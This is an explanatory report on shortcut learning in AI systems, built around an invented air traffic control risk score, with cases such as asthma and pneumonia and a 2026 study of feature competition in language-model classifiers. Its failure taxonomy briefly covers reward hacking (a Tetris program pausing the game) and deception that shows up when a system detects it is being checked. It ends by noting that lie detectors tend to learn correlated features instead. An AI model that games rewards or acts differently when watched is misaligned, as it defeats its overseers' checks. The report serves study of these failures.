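# Learned shortcuts that look like knowledge: hidden errors in AI systems, with an air traffic control example

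## Air traffic control and the example used throughout

Engineers use machine learning to build software by fitting a rule to examples instead of writing the rule by hand. Researchers call the fitted rule a shortcut if it works on the data used to build and test the system but relies on a relation that does not hold everywhere the system will be used. Until that relation breaks, the answers look sound, and the people who check them may even mistake the rule for a discovery.

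Air traffic control is a useful setting for studying the problem because controllers work to prevent the same events that a safety model would have to predict. Records of past traffic therefore mostly show cases where controllers succeeded, and a model trained on them can learn to rate a dangerous place as safe.

### Terms from machine learning

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Suppose an airline wants to estimate how many minutes an aircraft will need to climb from 20,000 to 30,000 feet. The input is a description of the flight, and the output is the number of minutes. The model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how much each part of the description affects the estimate. A neural network is a model with many parameters arranged in successive layers. Having so many parameters lets it fit complicated patterns but also makes it hard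 for a person to interpret.

The training data are the examples used to set the model's parameters. Here they are past climbs, each with the time it took. During training, a program runs the climbs through the model, compares each output with the recorded time, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program uses only the size of the error and does not take into account why a climb was fast or slow.

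A feature is a property of the input that the model can use, such as the aircraft's weight or the air temperature. Engineers choose some features in advance. A neural network can also form its own by combining the raw inputs, and its output may then depend on a property that nobody has named.

To find out whether the model has done more than memorise its examples, engineers use a held-out test, in which they keep some examples out of training, say one climb in ten, and measure the model's error on those. NATS, the company that runs en route air traffic control in the United Kingdom, tests trainees in a similar way, using exercises they have not seen beforehand. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, kept the same exercises hidden from experimental control software until its own examination. The held-out examples are new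 to the model, but they come from the same source as the training data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is applied to in use. If every climb in the airline's archive took place in winter, the model will make errors in July, when warm, thin air makes aircraft climb more slowly. The held-out test won't reveal this problem, because the held-out climbs also took place in winter. In air traffic control research, the shift often comes from the simulator. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning systems are frequently trained under idealised assumptions, such as perfect information and aircraft that can manoeuvre without limits, which leaves a large gap between their research results and real operations. A shift can also develop after a system enters service.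 *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting gradual loss of performance, known as model drift, among the ordinary risks of using AI.

### What an en route controller does

En route controllers manage aircraft between airports, during climb, cruise and descent. Each controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. Kent and colleagues divide the work into three parts: keeping aircraft apart, putting them in sequence, and agreeing with controllers of neighbouring sectors how each flight will pass from one sector to the next.

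In the basic course that NATS gives its trainees, as Carvell and colleagues describe it, any two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. Aircraft 3 miles apart are properly separated if one flies 2,000 feet above the other, and so are aircraft at the same height 8 miles apart. A loss of separation occurs when a pair falls below both minima at once, for instance at 3 miles and 500 feet. The aircraft are still some way from colliding, but two jets flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they cover 5 miles in twenty seconds.

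In this report, a conflict is a pair of aircraft that would lose separation if nobody intervened. Carvell and colleagues illustrate the task with two flights whose paths cross while the lower one is trying to climb. The controller can either let the lower aircraft climb only to a level 1,000 feet below the other, or turn the other aircraft to pass behind it, so that the first can climb without a limit. The basic course lasts five months and includes about thirty simulator exercises alongside the classroom work. Trainees learn a stricter habit than the separation minima require, which is to give instructions that will keep aircraft separated even if the controller says nothing more. A controller who works this way resolves a doubtful pair early, without waiting to see whether the aircraft will come too close, so there is no record of what would have happened otherwise.

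### Automation in late 2026

According to Carvell and colleagues, writing in January 2026, no operational system automates the controller's decisions. The tools in service predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, and the controller decides what to do. The closest they name to an exception is ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It was not yet in operation, and it relies on hand-made rules of thumb rather than recent AI techniques.

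This is little progress for more than fifty years of research. Carvell and colleagues largely blame researchers who simplify the task to suit their preferred technique until it is no longer the problem controllers face. Kent and colleagues add that networks trained by trial and error in a simulator are opaque, which makes them hard to verify, and that they tend to issue so many tiny corrections to heading or speed that no pilot could follow them over the radio. Their own system, Mallard, returns to rules written with the help of expert controllers. It tests each proposed instruction in a simulation of the airspace, with varying wind, slow pilots and failed radios, before committing to it. So far they have tried it only in simplified scenarios.

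The main news since January has come from the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. On 21 September 2026 it launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), built by the Boston company Air Space Intelligence under a twelve-year contract worth about $875 million. SMART predicts where congestion will build up hours or days ahead, which is a different problem from the one a controller handles at a radar screen. It uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* gives its purpose as cutting delays and cancellations, not improving safety.

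According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. From there the recommendations go to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. The developer's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, likewise said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the software serves the traffic managers who plan routes and schedules across the airspace, and that "the machine never makes a decision". On these accounts, the statement by Carvell and colleagues still holds for the separation of aircraft. However, American traffic managers now receive advice on what to do from a predictive system, whereas earlier tools mostly gave them forecasts.

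On 10 November, fifty days after launching SMART at the three large airports around Washington, the FAA announced that it would extend the system to all 22 of its en route centres. More than two dozen members of Congress had written on 9 October to ask for a suspension until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation period and of the standards SMART would have to meet before it went nationwide. AVweb notes that the November announcement left the questions about testing and training unanswered. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) carried a statement from the controllers' union that it had taken no part in design, testing or implementation. The FAA reports 180 rerouted flights, with an average saving of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That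 is a small sample from the agency's own count, and it covers only delay and fuel.

Three days after the extension, a communications failure stopped flights across the whole country for more than four hours. The new software was suspected but was not the cause. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported the same evening that officials had traced the failure to ageing equipment. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave a fuller account when he testified in Congress on 1 December. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a contractor's technician had forced through the set-up of a new router on a fibre line with an undetected fault, and a backup line then flooded the network with signals. The episode is not evidence for or against AI.

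A smaller FAA project is closer to the kind of model this report discusses. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, which relies on a report by Politico, describes a plan to use Foundry, a data platform from the defence contractor Palantir, to look for patterns in past airport safety problems. The agency wants to find places and practices that cause more trouble than usual, so that it can issue guidance or spend money there, and people are to review the findings. Safety records reflect both how dangerous a place is and how carefully people worked there, and any such search has to account for this. The following example centres on that problem, though nothing in the article suggests that Foundry has mishandled it.

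### The crossing example

The system described here is invented. All its numbers were chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real airspace.

An air traffic service trains a neural network on its past traffic. Each example is a pair of aircraft about to pass near each other, labelled with whether they went on to lose separation. The input gives their positions, heights, headings and speeds before any controller has acted, and whether their paths meet at a busy crossing point, where several heavily flown routes intersect. The network gives each new pair a score, its estimated probability that they will lose separation, and controllers read a low score as "safe to leave alone". The records don't include how closely a controller was watching.

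The records contain two million pairs, half at busy crossing points and half elsewhere. Without intervention, 5% of the pairs at busy points would lose separation, compared with 1% elsewhere. Controllers know the busy points are more dangerous and watch them closely, so they miss only 0.2% of the conflicts there, compared with 2% elsewhere.

| | Busy crossing points | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the records | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
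| Conflicts (pairs that would lose separation without intervention) | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of conflicts that controllers miss | 0.2% | 2% |
| Losses of separation in the records | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded rate of loss | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The network learns risk only from the outcomes. If it fits them well, its scores will average about 1 in 10,000 at busy crossing points and about 1 in 5,000 elsewhere, so it will have learned that a busy crossing carries half the risk of other airspace. But when a controller leaves a pair of aircraft alone, the risk at a busy crossing is five times as high as elsewhere.

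A line of algebra shows where the reversal comes from. Write *p* for the probability that a pair would lose separation if left alone, and *m* for the share of conflicts that controllers miss. The rate of loss in the records is then

*r* = *p* × *m*

which gives 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 at busy points and 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 elsewhere. The danger is five times as great at the busy points, but the share of missed conflicts is ten times smaller, and five times one tenth is one half. Had controllers missed 0.4% of the conflicts at busy points, the two recorded rates would have been equal. Any closer attention than that makes the more dangerous place look like the safer one, and the better the controllers do their job, the safer it looks.

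The score accurately estimates *r*, which is how often pairs of this kind lost separation while controllers were working on them. A controller deciding whether to leave a pair alone needs *p*, which the records do not contain because controllers at busy crossing points rarely left a conflict alone. The error is mistaking *r* for *p*, which is easy to do because both are called "the risk of losing separation".

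Now suppose the service puts the score into use, and controllers come to trust it so much that they leave alone half of the conflicts at busy crossing points. Over another million pairs there, the 25,000 conflicts they leave alone all become losses of separation. They handle the other 25,000 as carefully as before and miss 0.2% of them, which adds 50. Losses at the busy points rise from 100 to about 25,050, roughly 250 times as many. The score caused this increase by changing how controllers behave, while the aircraft, routes and volume of traffic stayed the same.

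The score would do harm even if controllers trusted it much less. If they left alone only one in a hundred conflicts at the busy crossings, all 500 of those would become losses of separation. With about 99 misses among the rest, the total would be about 600, six times the old figure. The example exaggerates in one respect, because it treats every conflict that a controller leaves alone or misses as a loss of separation. In practice, the tools that flag conflicts would prompt controllers to step in and prevent some of these losses, but the score would still wrongly rank the busy crossings as safer.

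## What a shortcut is, and how it differs from other errors

The score in the crossing example would pass a held-out test, because the held-out pairs come from the same years in which controllers watched the busy crossings closely. It would fail as soon as controllers watched them less closely. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, identify a shortcut by this combination of success on data from the same source and failure on data that differ from it.

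### Two definitions

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The held-out pictures have the same layout, so all three rules work on them too. When they moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on location.

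Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the kinds of data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others work on the training data but fail on held-out data, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on all three. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations.

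*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a shortcut by what the model uses, regardless of how well it scores. The paper divides the input features for a given task into relevant and irrelevant ones. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. In the paper's example, a program sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is irrelevant, because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would not.

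The two definitions usually agree. They differ when a model identifies birds by the background and every bird it will ever see appears against the matching one. Steinmann and colleagues would call that a shortcut, but under Geirhos and colleagues' definition it isn't one until somebody finds data on which the rule fails. People must think of the right shifted test to apply the Geirhos definition, and decide beforehand which features matter to apply the Steinmann definition.

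In the older statistical sense, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but machine learning researchers seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded a first sample of 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held on new data, resembled what a person would use, or did harm.

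The crossing example does not fit the stricter definition well, because whether two paths meet at a busy crossing is relevant to the danger. The network uses a relevant feature but gets the direction of its effect wrong. It is safer to define the terms by the relations between features and the answer. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a feature and the answer that does not reflect the relation the task is about. A shortcut relies on a relation that fails in some situations where the system is used. A core feature is a property of the input that bears on the right answer in every setting the system is meant for, as a bird's build does in the photographs.

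### Where spurious correlations come from

A causal diagram is a set of arrows in which "A → B" means that changing A would change B. Four small diagrams cover most of the cases.

The simplest is a common cause. For example, people who carry a cigarette lighter have more strokes (*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers). Smoking leads to both (lighter ← smoking → stroke), so taking the lighter away would not prevent strokes. Smoking is a confounder here, a factor that influences two things and so makes their association a misleading guide to the effect of one on the other. *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses* adds that a confounder must not itself be an effect of the exposure under study. Many machine learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature, which here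 would be the lighter. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this, and this report uses the word only in its causal sense.

In biased selection, the arrows run the other way, from two variables into selection for the data set. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model of covid-19 infection built on reports from a phone app. Suppose that people who exercise little and people with symptoms are both more likely to use the app. The diagram is exercise → app use ← infection. An active person who uses the app then tends to have some other reason for using it, often symptoms, so exercise is associated with infection among users even if exercise has no effect on infection.

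An artefact of recording is a mark left in the data by the way it was recorded. Bell and Wang retell a study in which Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from American hospitals. Technicians lay a small metal token on the patient, and its position differs slightly between hospitals. The networks used the token to recognise the hospital, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others. The diagram is token ← hospital → share of patients with pneumonia. It has the same shape as the common cause diagram, but the link depends on how staff take the X-rays. Geirhos and colleagues note that performance was surprisingly low on scans from hospitals new to the networks.

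When people have intervened in the past, a sign of danger affects the outcome in two ways. It leads directly to the bad outcome, but it also leads people to act, which prevents that outcome. If the data leave out the action, a model can learn only the combined effect. Steinmann and colleagues divide spurious correlations into those already present in the world and those that faulty sampling adds. Correlations caused by intervention belong to the first group, because the records can mislead even when they are complete and accurate, and collecting more of them would not help.

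### What the crossing score gets right and wrong

The same arrangement occurs in studies of drugs, where it is called confounding by indication. The reason for giving a treatment is itself linked to the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues take an example from a model of cardiovascular disease built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk drops to 8%. This drop is not a reason for her to stop the medication, because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, probably led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk.

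In the crossing example, the danger cues have the same role as the high blood pressure. They prompted controllers to watch closely, and they also made a loss of separation more likely. Close watching cut the share of missed conflicts to a tenth. But to an analyst using the records, it would seem only to halve the risk, because losses were half as frequent at the closely watched crossings as elsewhere. Most of the benefit doesn't show up in this comparison because controllers watched the most dangerous crossings most closely.

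The network makes a related mistake by linking the cue to the outcome and leaving out the action between them. Its score therefore correctly predicts outcomes under the old practice, but not what happens if nobody acts.

Van Geloven and colleagues use the term risk "under current care" for what such a model estimates. Their paper *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) contrasts this with the untreated risk, which is the risk in a hypothetical world without the treatment. It argues that a model which simply ignores treatment cannot inform the decision to start it. When people act on such a prediction, they change the care it assumed and make the prediction false. Medical statisticians call this the prediction paradox, and the crossing score has the same problem once controllers rely on it.

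### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known real case fits the same diagram. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project of the mid-1990s that tested machine learning for predicting each pneumonia patient's probability of death. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals expose them to other infections.

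Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. On one data set the network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features. On another, the network led by about 0.02.

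The project also tried a program that learned explicit rules. It was less accurate, but people could read what it learned. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the project's doctors thought the rule was probably a true pattern. Asthmatic patients notice trouble with their breathing early and seek help sooner. Hospitals admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

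Hospitals relying on a model that rated these patients as low risk would have sent home the people who most needed a bed. Van Geloven and colleagues state the assumption behind the plan, which was that a patient with a low probability of death when treated in hospital would also have had a low probability of death at home. This assumption was false for asthmatics.

The team chose logistic regression over the neural network for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but people could see and change its asthma weight. Caruana and colleagues stress that they could have repaired the network for asthma too, but they were worried about patterns nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

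Twenty years later they returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They used a newer kind of model that is about as accurate as a neural network but lets a reader plot each feature's contribution. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that had gone unnoticed in the 1990s. They suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, but say that this needs investigation.

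Two parts of the story have less support than most retellings suggest. Doctors attributed the asthma pattern to intensive care, but neither account reports a comparison of asthmatics who received it with those who did not. Simpler models had learned the pattern, and the researchers inferred that the network had too, without looking inside it. Both inferences are plausible, and the pattern appeared in three kinds of model. The network was never used to treat patients, so the case is evidence that models learn such rules, but not of how often they hurt patients.

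Caruana points out that an insurance company should use the pattern to forecast how many patients will survive and how much money to set aside for their care, because its forecasts assume that doctors will keep treating patients as they do now. The model is correct for that purpose but dangerous for deciding which patients to admit, so whether the pattern counts as an error depends on how it is used. Similarly, the crossing score would suit an air traffic service that only wanted to forecast next year's number of losses under existing practice.

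### Clever Hans and the tank detector

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to understand questions in human language. According to Steinmann and colleagues, careful examination showed that Hans was reading slight changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when he could not see it. "Clever Hans behaviour" is now another name for a model's reliance on an unintended cue.

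The tank story is less well established. In the usual version, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of woods with tanks and 100 without, trained the network on half of them, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried its own photographs and got results no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy weather from sunny weather.

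In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Kaufman looked for the story's source. The earliest printed version he found, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, already calls it a "legend". A book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year repeats the story almost word for word, without calling it a legend or citing a source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects several dozen retellings and related anecdotes, shows that they disagree on nearly everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were, which photographs were sunny, and how the mistake was discovered.

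The essay also gives a likely origin for the story. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a tank-detecting network and had suggested from the audience that it was only separating bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and his colleague Randall published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964, and a related report from 1962 describes a processing step that removes overall brightness. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. That secrecy leaves some doubt, but no record of a failure has surfaced, and the story is probably a legend.

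Its popularity is still a reason to be cautious about other examples. The same essay points out that in one widely told case, where a network separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, researchers had trained a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. It also argues that such failures are not especially common or serious in modern image recognition. The X-ray study at least shows that they can happen unintentionally.

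### Telling shortcuts from other failures

A wrong answer can have many causes, and the remedies differ. Each failure below is paired with a question, and a "yes" suggests that failure rather than a shortcut.

| Failure | Question |
|---|---|
| Random error | Do the mistakes on similar inputs scatter in both directions? |
| Overfitting | Does the error jump on held-out examples from the same source? |
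| Reward hacking | Did the behaviour that scored well in training already defeat the purpose there? |
| Goal misgeneralization | In new conditions, does the system act skilfully towards the wrong end? |
| Deliberate deception | Does the system have the right answer and give a different one? |

Random error comes from noise, such as small inaccuracies in a measured position, and largely cancels when averaged over many aircraft. The crossing score is too low at every busy crossing, so averaging does not remove the error.

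An overfitted model has memorised chance details of its training examples. A model of climb times, for instance, might have stored each flight in the archive. An overfitted model fails the held-out test, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut passes it.

Reward hacking arises in systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead paused the game so that it could not lose. They count this as shortcut learning, and to some extent they also include adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that overturn the answer. Reward hacking is better kept separate, because a shortcut gives correct answers during training, whereas pausing was useless from the first time the program did it, as anyone watching the training could have seen. The crossing example resembles reward hacking in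 that the service chose to predict recorded losses when it needed to know the danger. It is still a shortcut, because the recorded losses were accurate and the scores matched them.

Goal misgeneralization concerns systems that choose actions in pursuit of an aim. For example, a program might learn to guide aircraft to their exit points in a simulator where every exit lies to the east. In a sector whose exits lie to the north, it might still keep all the aircraft separated but deliver them to the eastern edge, applying the skill it learned to the wrong aim. A spurious correlation also causes this failure, so the two categories overlap. The crossing network, however, only produces a number and does not steer anything.

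To deceive, a system must represent the right answer and give a different one because of its effect on the reader. One sign of this would be answers that change when the system can detect that it is being checked. The crossing network cannot deceive anyone in this sense, because the records don't show what happens when controllers leave a conflict alone, so the network has no better answer to hide.

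### Hard cases

Some correlations always hold even though neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang point out that the height of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night, because both follow the phase of the moon. Lighting a lamp on the beach will not raise the sea, so a statistician calls the correlation spurious, but a model could predict the tides from moonlight reasonably well. If the relation holds wherever people use the model, the rule is not a shortcut. The hard part is knowing whether it does. We know from astronomy why tides and moonlight are related. A long record of success is not enough evidence, because the crossing score would have had one too, until the day controllers acted on it.

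A feature can be spurious even when it correlates perfectly with a class. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one class and so does not predict the class, as when water appears behind both ducks and sparrows. This definition excludes a background that always accompanies one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and they are right. If every waterbird in a collection stood in front of water and no landbird did, the background would be just as irrelevant. The collection would only lack conflicting cases, which are inputs where the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers. The pictures of stars and moons also lacked such cases, so nothing in them could have led the network to prefer shape.

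A core feature can also mislead when a model applies it outside its valid range. Suppose the airline's model of climb times learns from aircraft of 50 to 80 tonnes that each extra tonne adds a few seconds, and the airline then uses it for a 300-tonne aircraft with far more powerful engines. The estimate will be much too long. The rule passes a held-out test and fails on shifted data, so it is a shortcut under the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues. Steinmann and colleagues would disagree, because weight is relevant to climbing. "Extrapolation error" is a better name, because within its range the model relied on the relation the task is about. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can see from the input alone that 300 tonnes lies outside the training data, and can have the program refuse to answer. They can't catch the wrong score for a pair of aircraft at a busy crossing this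 way, because the pair looks like a million others in the records.

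## Why training settles on the shortcut

A shortcut and a core feature can both fit the training data, and the training program has no information about which will keep working. If a model has only two weights, we can work out by hand which feature it comes to rely on.

### A calculation with two features

Suppose every example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1. The core feature has size 1 and always has the sign of the label. The shortcut has size 3, with the sign of the label in 95% of examples and the opposite sign in the rest. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results into a score:

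*s* = *w*₁ × core + *w*₂ × shortcut

The model answers +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. If *w*₁ were positive and *w*₂ were zero, the model would be right every time.

Training reduces the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), which is small when the score is large and has the right sign. The gradient measures how quickly the loss falls as a weight rises, and the program moves each weight in proportion to it. For a single example, the gradient is the feature's value times the label, times the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. Both weights start at zero, where that probability is 0.5. Averaged over all examples, the gradients are

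core: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

shortcut: 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

After one step, the shortcut has both the larger weight and the larger magnitude, so it contributes 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 to the score, about eight times the core feature's 0.5. The model now gets 95% of the examples right but every conflicting case wrong, even though the core feature always predicts the right answer.

More training corrects this, because the data contain exceptions. As the model becomes confident about the ordinary examples, they contribute less to the gradient, and the exceptions it gets wrong contribute more. If each step is 0.1 times the gradient, the model gets all the exceptions wrong for a little over 200 steps and then gets them right. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that a linear model trained on data like these approaches the maximum-margin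 solution. Apart from overall scale, this is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here those weights are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, so the shortcut ends up with no influence.

If the two features always agree in training, the maximum-margin weights are 0.1 on the core feature and 0.3 on the larger one, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. The core feature alone would need a weight of 1 to reach the same score. The larger feature gets more weight because each unit of weight on it adds three times as much to the score. When the features conflict, a case that should score positive instead scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Further training doesn't change this, even with more examples of the same kind, because every example pushes the two weights up in the same ratio of one to three.

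The crossing network has worse training data than either version of this model. In the calculation, the core feature always agrees with the training labels, so training could find a better rule. In the crossing records, "busy crossings are safer" fits the labels best, so even a perfect training method would learn it. The research on neural networks instead concerns why they learn a shortcut even when their data support a better rule.

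### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

The linear model recovers in the version with exceptions partly because its core feature is as simple to use as its shortcut. Shah and colleagues built data whose features differ in complexity, though each is enough to determine the label by itself. One threshold on the simple feature separates the two classes. Along each complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a rule needs four or six thresholds.

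In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks trained on one simple feature and many complex ones used only the simple one, a preference called simplicity bias. The researchers tested this by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was missing from the data, the networks learned the complex ones with 100% accuracy.

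The bias towards the simple feature persisted when that feature was less reliable. Shah and colleagues made it predict the label correctly only 95% of the time, kept the seven-band features perfectly predictive, and trained networks of six sizes. All scored between 94% and 95% on held-out data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Their accuracy on the training data was at least 98%, so they had fitted most of the exceptions, presumably by memorising them individually. The exceptions did not shift the networks to the more complex features, as they eventually shifted weight to the core feature in the linear model. A search over four training settings made no difference, though Shah and colleagues note that this doesn't show the bias is impossible to remove.

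They found the same thing with pictures. Each image had a handwritten zero or one stacked on a photograph of a car or a truck. The networks ignored the photograph, although a network given only the photographs could classify them with 95.4% accuracy. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier work relied on semi-synthetic data like these images because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much smaller than the networks used in practice.

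Gradient starvation is one mechanism behind the bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the case where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. In the two-feature calculation, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. That probability starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.05 once the shortcut alone gives the example a score of 3 on the correct side. The example then contributes less than a tenth as much to learning anything else as it did at the start.

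*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, extends the idea to any feature that a network learns faster than the others. In its opening example, a small network sorts points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes, the network learns only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training doesn't make it use the other coordinate, nor does a different optimiser or several standard methods against overfitting. The training loss is already negligible, so the network has almost nothing left to learn from.

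### Predictive and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that the word "simple" conflates. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the two-feature calculation, the shortcut is less predictive than the core feature (95% against 100%) but more available, because its values are three times as large.

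In one study, researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most equally predictive, and varied how strongly each appeared in the input. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some reliance on a correlated feature is reasonable. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the one that appeared more strongly. If the difference in strength was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. In images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied on whichever shape was larger, even when it was less predictive.

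This suggests that backgrounds so often become shortcuts in photographs partly because they fill more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues tested this on the landbirds and waterbirds. When they took the colour out of the background or removed patches of it, networks got better at naming birds photographed against the wrong background.

Hermann and colleagues also proved, for simplified two-layer networks, that availability biases a nonlinear network but not a linear one. The linear result is compatible with the calculation above, where the size of the shortcut mattered a great deal in a linear model. In that calculation, size only delayed the right answer when the data included exceptions to the shortcut, and it decided the final weights only when there were no exceptions. The features in Hermann and colleagues' experiments did sometimes disagree, so a linear model had the examples it needed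 to weigh one feature against the other. Their nonlinear networks remained biased despite having the same examples.

The two properties are harder to separate outside such a laboratory. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts in trained networks and found that it rose with the correlation between shortcut and label. When the bird photographs contained two shortcuts, the measure detected only the one that the network learned faster.

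### A ranking of features in text

Availability is easy to set in artificial data but hard to measure in real text. In 2026, researchers approached this problem by making features compete. They took a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and trained it further as a classifier. One class contained only computer code with Spanish text and the other only ordinary English prose, so the classifier could succeed by recognising either the language or the code. The researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and code with English text, neither of which appeared in the classifier's training data, and found that it had learned to recognise the language.

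They repeated this with 37 features, including formal tone, hedging, sentence length, medical subject matter and lying. These gave 663 usable pairs, and they ran each pair twice, with the correlation in opposite directions, for 1,326 contests. Most contests used a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained classifiers either by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, or by fitting a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and leaves the model unchanged.

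A single rating per feature, like a chess rating, predicted most of the results. When the researchers left out one pair of features and calculated the ratings from the other pairs, the higher-rated feature won the omitted contest 92% of the time with fine-tuning and 96% with probes. Conspicuous features, such as the language of the text or spelling with digits in place of letters, ranked near the top. Lying, harmful advice, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies is therefore likely to learn almost any other feature that accompanies the lies in its training data instead of lying itself.

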